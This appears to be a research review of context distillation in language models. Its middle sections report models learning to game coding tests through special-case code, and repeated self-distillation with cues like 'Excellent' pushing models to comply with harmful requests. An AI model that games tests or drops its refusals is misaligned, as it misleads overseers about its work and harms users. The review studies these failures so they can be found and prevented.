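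This method identified the hidden topic with a score of 0.83 when the teacher model was known and 0.46 when it wasn't, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So some of what passes a filter is ordinary meaning, too faint to notice in any one answer but detectable across thousands. Different teachers seem to express the same bias through different words, which would explain why it helps to know the teacher.

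Students can also pick up more than the preference itself. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher model with a visual preference, such as one for pandas, produced numerical labels for an unrelated task. A student with the same starting weights acquired part of the preference from these labels. With animal names removed, the wording of the student's answers was closer to the teacher's than a control student's was on 168 examples, farther on 71, and equally close on 95. In some settings the transfer grew with the amount of training data, so a small pilot could miss it.

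### Honest solutions that taught a model to game tests

Discarding the bad answers did not make a risky prompt safe to use in an experiment that ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) reported on the forum LessWrong in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was always incorrect. The model could pass that test only by writing code that treats the test's input as a special case. Their system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and 28 percent of its answers contained such special-case code.

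To collect only honest solutions, the team sampled ten answers to each problem, used another model to reject those that gamed a test, and checked the rest by hand. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by code. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed and another with the prompt included. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained without the prompt gamed the tests significantly more often than the original model, while the copy trained with it gamed them less often.

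Both copies learned from the same honest solutions, written by the model itself, so they directly compare training with and without the context. The result in the copy trained without the context is still odd, because every answer in its training data ended in an honest solution.

The reasoning in the training examples is the most likely source of this behavior. The team had a model examine the examples and found that half mentioned a test case, 32 percent contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test expects 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model points out the error, considers adding a condition to get around it, and then writes the correct function. A student trained on this example learns from the correct function, but also from reasoning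 that considers a special case when nobody has suggested one.

Several commenters objected that this makes the result less surprising, because the text openly contained the trait. One suggested that a model has much weaker expectations about its reasoning than about its final answer. The French arithmetic shows why this would matter. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a model solves problems honestly 90 percent of the time by default and mentions the tests 5 percent of the time. In the training data, these figures are 100 and 50 percent. The slopes are then

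honest solution: 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10

mention of tests: 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45.

The push towards thinking about tests is more than four times as strong as the push towards honest code. If a model gamed the tests 80 percent of the time by default, the slope for honest code would be 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80, and the push towards honest code should outweigh the push towards thinking about tests.

Results from other models follow this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the prompt increased gaming in GPT-4o. The same training reduced gaming in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often gamed the tests to begin with. In every model tested, removing the prompt from training led to more gaming than keeping it. The team concluded from this that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, since it should work poorly across different base models. They thought it might still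 contribute to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. All the models came from OpenAI, though, so a model from another company would have been a cleaner test.

The team agreed with commenters that training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable next experiment. Responding to a suggestion to filter out reasoning that mentions tests, the lead author predicted that halving such mentions would shrink the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in the other models. Later, ariana_azarbal wrote that the trait probably passes through both the suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning of the prompt. The two are hard to separate because much of the subliminal signal could be in the wording of the reasoning.

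Another objection concerned the post's most striking comparison, in which training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much gaming as standard training on only gamed solutions. Standard training kept the instruction to game tests in the system prompt. A commenter argued that nobody who wanted to teach a model to game tests would do this, since the model would mostly learn to follow the prompt. The criticism is fair, and the explaining-away account supports it. A better comparison in the post is with training on gamed solutions without the prompt, which produced the most gaming of all, so discarding the gamed solutions did help. The main finding doesn't depend on the disputed comparison, because it comes from comparing the trained model with the untrained one.

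Others wondered whether the filtering had worked. The lead author replied that the team had checked by hand and removed two or three gamed solutions that the judge model missed. The team had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, in which the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed. Both versions use the same set of coding problems, so it's unclear how general the effect is. The team doesn't think the effect explains why today's leading models game tests.

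### A friendly word, repeated

In the owl and coding experiments, someone reading the teacher's prompt could have guessed what the student would learn. They could not have guessed it from the prompts in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). The experiments used 20 harmful requests that two models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, initially refused or answered safely. The teacher received a short cue with each request, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher without the cue. Adding these cues to the original models' prompts either lowered compliance with harmful requests or left it unchanged.

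Their procedure was ordinary context distillation, except that the student became the next teacher after every update. The table shows how often the models complied after training with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test that shares no requests with the training set. These results are for models trained on text written by the teacher, with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Model | Before training | After repeated distillation |
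|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% |
| Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% |

The cue about owls raised compliance to as much as 89 percent in Phi-4. When the student wrote the training text, the increases were smaller but still large. "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47 and 57 percent in the two models, and the owl cue raised it to 73 percent in Qwen3. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", left compliance roughly unchanged or reduced it. Scores on grade-school math and instruction following didn't fall, so a developer who tested only general abilities would have missed the increase in compliance.

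These percentages are close to the worst the researchers could produce. For each cue, they excluded the stages of training at which the model often wrote nonsense, then reported results from the stage at which it scored as most harmful on a separate set of questions. With enough further training, the models collapsed into nonsense, for example by repeating the cue.

Two more controls connect the rise in compliance to the changing teacher. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher at the original model and repeatedly distilled the same 20 safe answers, compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers slightly lowered it. Ye and colleagues had also found that a teacher should stay fixed, though they were concerned with performance on games and medical questions.

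The difference between a fixed and a changing teacher is easy to see with logits. Suppose a model begins its reply in some unusual way 2 percent of the time, which is a logit of −3.89, and a cue always adds 0.5 to that logit. With a frozen teacher, the student's target is −3.39, or about 3 percent, and it stays there however long training lasts. If the student becomes the teacher after fully matching it, the logit after *n* rounds is

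*z*ₙ = −3.89 + 0.5*n*,

which after ten rounds is 1.11, or 75 percent. A cue that subtracts 0.5 each time would drive the same opening almost to zero. A nudge too small to notice in one round can therefore come to dominate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. As training went on, the model's predictions moved away from the original ones mainly in the first few tokens of each answer, and earlier work had found that safety training acts largely on those tokens. A model that no longer opens with a refusal may go on to comply. Under this hypothesis, the control cue would instead strengthen the openings that lead to refusals. But "Excellent" didn't make the original model more compliant, so it isn't obvious why repeated nudges would. Perhaps the cue at first shifts the opening words without changing whether the model complies, or perhaps its effect changes as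 the model does.

The rise was larger in bigger models. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed a slight decrease, while the 32-billion-parameter version showed a rise of 64 percentage points. According to the researchers, this happens because larger models react more strongly to what is in their context, so there is more to pass on in each round.

They also replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user who was friendly and had instructions to accept refusals. Compliance in Qwen3 14B rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent when the teacher wrote the text and 55 percent when the student did. The user praised whatever the student wrote, including unsafe answers once they began to appear, which could have encouraged more of them. But with teacher-written text, the user only expressed a wish for clear or practical explanations before seeing any answer, and compliance rose at least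 as far, so praise for bad answers can't be the main cause of that increase.

Progressive misalignment therefore differs from subliminal learning. The owl-loving teacher had its trait from the start and passed it on, whereas no first-round teacher here was inclined to comply more. The experiment gives little reason to worry about a single round of distillation from a fixed model, but it matters for developers who plan to let a model improve itself by distilling one version into the next.

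### Can people tell what a model will learn by reading the prompt?

An informal proposal from 2026 depends on this being possible. It is meant as an alternative to reinforcement learning with automatic grading, which rewards whatever the grader accepts, including cheating. Developers would search for short written advice that makes the model better at a task, then distill that advice into the weights with on-policy training. A model could automate the search by proposing changes to the advice and keeping the highest-scoring versions. People would read each text before distillation and edit or reject any they disliked. The claimed advantage is that every change to the weights would come with a readable description of what it does.

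One example comes from a competition set up by the mathematician Terence Tao. Entrants write a cheat sheet that helps a language model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. The leading entry was a long, terse list of rules to apply in order, with worked examples. A mathematician could check each rule, but it would be much harder to tell what else a model might learn from practicing such a rigid routine on thousands of questions.

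The owl experiment supports this proposal. A developer could have guessed what the student would learn by reading the prompt "You love owls", but not by inspecting the 10,000 lists of numbers used for training. In the coding experiment, too, the system prompt was a better warning than the honest solutions it helped produce.

But readers of a text that describes one change may not foresee others, such as the risk-averse students' preference for immediate rewards. They also can't easily tell how well a text will distill, as the "I am" and "Whenever" constitutions showed. An automated search makes this more worrying, because it would choose texts for their effect on a score, while readers would see only the wording.

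Progressive misalignment is the hardest case for the proposal, since no one would have rejected the word "Excellent". The proposal calls for many successive updates, possibly thousands, each applied to a model that earlier ones had changed, though it would not repeat a single cue in that way. It is unknown whether side effects from many different texts would add up or cancel out. Developers could find out by writing down what they expect from each text before distilling it, then comparing the new model with the original on tests unrelated to the task. A second student, distilled from an equally long but irrelevant text, would show which unexpected changes came from the training procedure.

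## Do the new defaults hold when the context returns or the setting changes?

A distilled model often does worse at its task when it gets its original context back, sometimes worse than it did with that context before training. Distilled behavior has held up better in long conversations. Few researchers have trained a distilled model further to see what survives, and none of the studies discussed here gave one a system prompt with instructions to do the opposite of what it had learned.

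Distillation can cause unwanted changes in how the student behaves when the context returns. Let *s* be the student's probabilities without the context, *s*⁺ its probabilities with the context, and *q* the teacher's probabilities. On-policy distillation reduces D(*s* ‖ *q*), which doesn't include *s*⁺. If teacher and student start as the same model, *s*⁺ equals *q* at first. But *s* and *s*⁺ come from the same weights, so each update that moves *s* towards *q* also moves *s*⁺, and the loss doesn't penalize any resulting gap between *s*⁺ and *q*.

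In the French example, the prompt raised the probability of French from 2 to 95 percent, an increase of about 6.8 in the logit. After perfect distillation, the student speaks French 95 percent of the time without the prompt. If the prompt returns and has no further effect, the probability stays at 95 percent. If it adds another 6.8 to the logit, the probability rises to 99.99 percent. The distillation loss is zero in both cases because it is measured without the prompt. Applying the effect twice does no harm here, but it could with a prompt that halves the length of answers from 400 words to 200. If the trained weights already halve the length, adding the prompt might cut answers to 100 words and leave out something the user needs.

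### Fourteen students with their context restored

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, using data and code from Ye and colleagues. The context was a system prompt for answering medical questions or recognizing harmful text in eight combinations, advice on playing Sokoban or Frozen Lake in four, and general guidance on solving math problems in two. The teacher and student were the same model except in two of the game combinations, where the teacher had 4 billion parameters and the student had 1.7 billion.

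Their main measure is harm, the chance that restoring the context overturns a correct answer:

harm = P(wrong with the context | right without it).

On the medical questions, for example, the Llama-3.2-3B student answered 74.8 percent correctly without the prompt, 65.3 percent with it, and 63.1 percent under both conditions. Adding the prompt therefore changed correct answers to wrong ones on 11.7 percent of all questions, or about 16 percent of those the student had got right without it. It corrected wrong answers on only 2.2 percent of all questions.

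All figures in the table are percentages. Scores are win rates for the games and accuracy for the rest. The last column shows the harm after training with a remedy that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Task and student | Original, no context | Original, with context | Student, no context | Student, with context | Harm | Harm with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
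| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
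| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3 | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Math, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Wang and colleagues classify the returning context as harmful in eight of the 14 combinations, where it lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by more than 9 points in four of these and by about 2 points or less in the other four. In five of the remaining six combinations, accuracy rose by 1 to 13 points when the context returned. Where the rise was large, part of the context's effect had evidently not moved into the weights.

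In 10 of the 14 combinations, the student did worse with the context than the original model had, though by less than 2 points in four of them. Training had apparently weakened these students' ability to use the context. The largest loss was on Frozen Lake, where Qwen3-4B fell from 75.8 to 52.6 percent. But distillation hadn't improved this model's unprompted play, so its harm of 41 percent isn't evidence that a newly learned default broke down.

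The experiment also lacks a baseline for the harm figures. The models played each game once per condition and chose their moves partly at random. A model that wins half its games by luck would lose about half of those wins on a replay, even with the same prompt. Chance could explain most of the 1.7B model's 15.9 percent harm in math, because its accuracy was the same with and without the context. The net drops of 11 to 18 points in three of the game combinations are more reliable evidence of harm.

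On the medical and safety questions, the models always chose their most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. The medical result for Qwen3-8B gives a rough floor, because its system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant." Restoring that prompt overturned 3.7 percent of correct answers, compared with 11 to 16 percent for the other three medical students. All of these results come from a single training run per combination.

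### Training the model to give the same answer either way

The remedy, called No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

*L* = D(*s* ‖ *q*) + β D(*s̄* ‖ *s*⁺).

Here *s̄* is the student's current output without the context, treated as a fixed target, and β sets the strength of the new term. The first term still trains the student to match the teacher, while the second moves the student's output with the context towards its output without it. Because *s̄* is fixed within each update, training can't reduce the second term by moving the unprompted output towards the prompted one. Wang and colleagues mostly used β = 0.5. The method reuses the student's existing answers, so it needs only one more pass through the model at each training step.

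A standard inequality connects the second term to behavior. If the KL divergence between the two output distributions, summed over a whole answer, averages *K* nats, then restoring the context changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(*K*/2) on average. With *K* = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. For a 100-token answer, that *K* is only 0.0002 nats per token, so the limit is useful only when the two distributions are nearly identical.

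Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Three of the game combinations accounted for about two thirds of the total reduction, while the other 11 combinations averaged about 3 points. Accuracy without the context generally stayed the same or improved.

A more obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the context. This worked badly on the medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy with the context fell to about 66 percent by the tenth step before recovering slowly. Wang and colleagues point out that a teacher may have several good ways to answer. The student could learn one with the context and another without it, so that both outputs are close to the teacher's but far from each other.

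They also tested Qwen3-4B on 16 Sokoban positions. They took answers written without the advice, ran them through the model with and without the advice in front, and compared the hidden states at each layer. In the original model, the two sets of states diverged from the middle layers onward. Ordinary distillation narrowed the difference, although its loss has no term for this. With anchoring, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed above about 0.997 in every layer.

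That similarity may mean either that the model has absorbed the advice so fully that reading it adds nothing, or that it has learned to ignore the advice. On Frozen Lake, the 1.7B student became more consistent with anchoring because it made less use of helpful information in its context. After ordinary distillation, it still benefited from the context and won 86.5 percent of games with it. Anchoring reduced this to 70.1 percent, raised the harm, and improved unprompted play by only about a point.

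Anchoring also helped outside the distilled task. Ordinary distillation on the medical questions substantially lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at recognizing harmful text. With anchoring, the model kept much more of that accuracy, whether or not the context was present.

### When the context contains the answer

Park and colleagues taught models invented news and found that fine-tuning could make a model worse at using the news when it was in the prompt. As Qwen2.5-7B got better at answering questions about world events from memory, it got worse at answering them with the news item in the prompt. They call this the curse of overexposure, and saw it in most of their training runs but not all. The result is surprising because a fact should remain useful when it is repeated, even if an instruction may become redundant or confusing.

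The curse also appeared when models were trained on the plain text of the news, so it is not specific to context distillation. It is roughly the reverse of contextual shadowing, in which having the news in the training input kept models from learning it in their weights. Park and colleagues suspect that too much exposure to the news damages whatever the model uses to learn from its prompt, but they couldn't identify the cause.

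Longer training often restored the lost accuracy. Their models trained on about 61,000 examples per run, while those in *When Context Returns* trained on at most 12,800 answers, so training may have ended before some of those students could recover. The 1.7B Frozen Lake student fits this explanation, because its harm peaked at about 70 percent after 20 to 30 steps and ended at 5.6 percent. Most of the others don't fit it, since on average over the 12 medical, safety and game combinations, the context became a disadvantage late in training, with no sign yet of recovery.

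Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in *Prompt Baking*. They distilled worked examples into Llama 3 for six tests of math, coding and reasoning. The unprompted students scored within 1.4 points of the prompted original on every test. On some tests, restoring the examples raised scores above those of the prompted original. On grade-school math, the student with its examples restored reached about 81 percent, compared with the 79.6 percent Meta had published for the original model with the same examples. Restoring a distilled instruction often gave larger gains.

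Unlike the procedure in *When Context Returns*, theirs used training text written by the teacher, a forward KL loss, and training that changed only a small set of added weights. Any of these differences, or the choice of context, could have preserved the model's response to the prompt. A second set of worked examples is unlikely to contradict the first, whereas a repeated instruction to justify every answer might change how the model answers. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

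A model can also apply distilled facts to questions that don't mention them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters from 2025, which were not in its earlier training data. Some test questions depended on these facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The distilled model got 98 percent of these questions right, compared with 80 percent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs in the ordinary way.

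### An instruction given only once

Meta's Ghost Attention removes only part of the context. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to forget an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns of conversation. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the solution:

1. Take an existing conversation and add the instruction to every user message.
2. Have the latest version of the chat model write the next answer.
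3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first, and train the model on that answer alone.

When human evaluators asked for the persona's name or favorite hobby, the model trained without Ghost Attention answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10 percent of the time at turn 4, and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly every time up to turn 20, where the test stopped. It also kept following some instructions that were not in the training data, such as answering only in haiku.

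The model learned to keep following an instruction it had read many turns earlier, but it did not adopt Napoleon as its default character. The training instructions varied in persona, hobby and language, and the relevant one was always present in the first message, so training did not favor making any of them permanent. The explaining-away account predicts this result when the prompt is only partly removed. With a single early instruction, the model already behaved correctly at turn 2 but not at turn 6, so most of what remained to learn was persistence.

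Removing the prompt entirely from training can also make behavior persist. Bhargava and colleagues found that distilled personas and instructions kept nearly the same influence over long dialogues, while the same text in a prompt lost its influence. Maiya and colleagues found that, before they added their introspection stage, a model could still depart from its distilled persona if the conversation contained an answer in another voice.

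### What survives further training?

The most direct evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions, call software tools and reason about medical cases in three successive stages. The teacher saw an expert's answer to each question and the student did not. The student kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones. A copy trained on the same skills by ordinary fine-tuning began to lose each skill as soon as it started learning the next.

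Each copy used the same method for every stage, so this comparison can't distinguish between two explanations. Distilled skills may be unusually durable, or distillation may do unusually little damage to what the model already knows. The second explanation has some support. On the tool task, the teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model ended up 1.26 nats away. Researchers could separate the explanations by distilling a skill and then fine-tuning the model on something else in the ordinary way, and by using the two methods in the reverse order.

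In a much smaller test, Bhargava and colleagues distilled two news items in sequence, one about the arrest of Telegram's founder and one about his release. On 20 questions about both events, the model scored 5 percent before training, 55 percent after learning the first item, and 77.5 percent after learning both, so the second round evidently didn't erase the first. The original model scored 80 percent with both items in its prompt. When two items contradicted each other, such as Joe Biden staying in the presidential race and dropping out, the result depended on which came last, although this finding is preliminary.

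The distilled quirks in AuditBench also survived further training, but that training targeted only the models' confessions and left the quirks themselves alone.

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so whether new defaults survive that stage matters most in practice. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Before that, they had trained three of the versions on documents about Anthropic's constitution, and two of those three also on conversations chosen to show good conduct or to explain the model's values. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth. This is encouraging, but training on such documents is not context distillation, and the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same conduct as the earlier training. None of these studies tests whether a distilled behavior survives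 rewards that favor something else.

### Prompts that ask for the opposite

A default should normally give way to a clear instruction. A model that is sarcastic by default but can't be serious on request has a fixed trait, which is usually less useful. Testing whether a distilled behavior gives way would require distilling it, asking for its opposite in the system prompt, and comparing the model's responses with the original model's under the same instruction. None of the studies discussed here ran this test.

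Maiya and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model follows an instruction that contradicts its new default. They told their models to drop any role-play, but didn't ask for a contrary trait. Ye and colleagues found that distillation hardly changed their student models' ability to follow unrelated instructions, which suggests that those models would still obey a contrary one.

### Does failure with the context mean the default was never there?

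If a default is what a model does without special instructions, a student model that performs well without the context has acquired the default, regardless of what it does when the context returns. Wang and colleagues set a higher standard, arguing that the context should be redundant for a model that has truly absorbed it, just as a person who has memorized a textbook shouldn't do worse when allowed to consult it. This comparison suits facts better than instructions, because a person told twice to "be brief" may reasonably conclude that the first attempt was too long.

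On the narrower definition, most of the failures show only that nobody trained the student's response to the prompt. A more worrying possibility is that the students in *When Context Returns*, which always trained with an empty system prompt, may have learned a behavior that depends on the system prompt being empty. This would be conditionalization in the context-removed copy. Any added text might then weaken the behavior, and the new default would be of little practical use because many real applications use a system prompt.

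The student's score without the prompt may also be misleading. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation can improve performance even when the teacher's context is a generic instruction that contains no information about the task. The gains were larger when the instruction made the teacher less uncertain about its next token. A student could therefore improve by becoming more certain of its own next token without absorbing what the context contains, and much of that content would still be new to it when the context returned.

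To help separate these cases, researchers could test each student with its original context, a paraphrase of that context, and an irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text disrupted the behavior as much as the original context did, the behavior would depend on an empty prompt and would hardly count as a default. If only the original and its paraphrase disrupted it, the default would be intact, and the problem would be how the student combines what it has learned with a context that repeats it.
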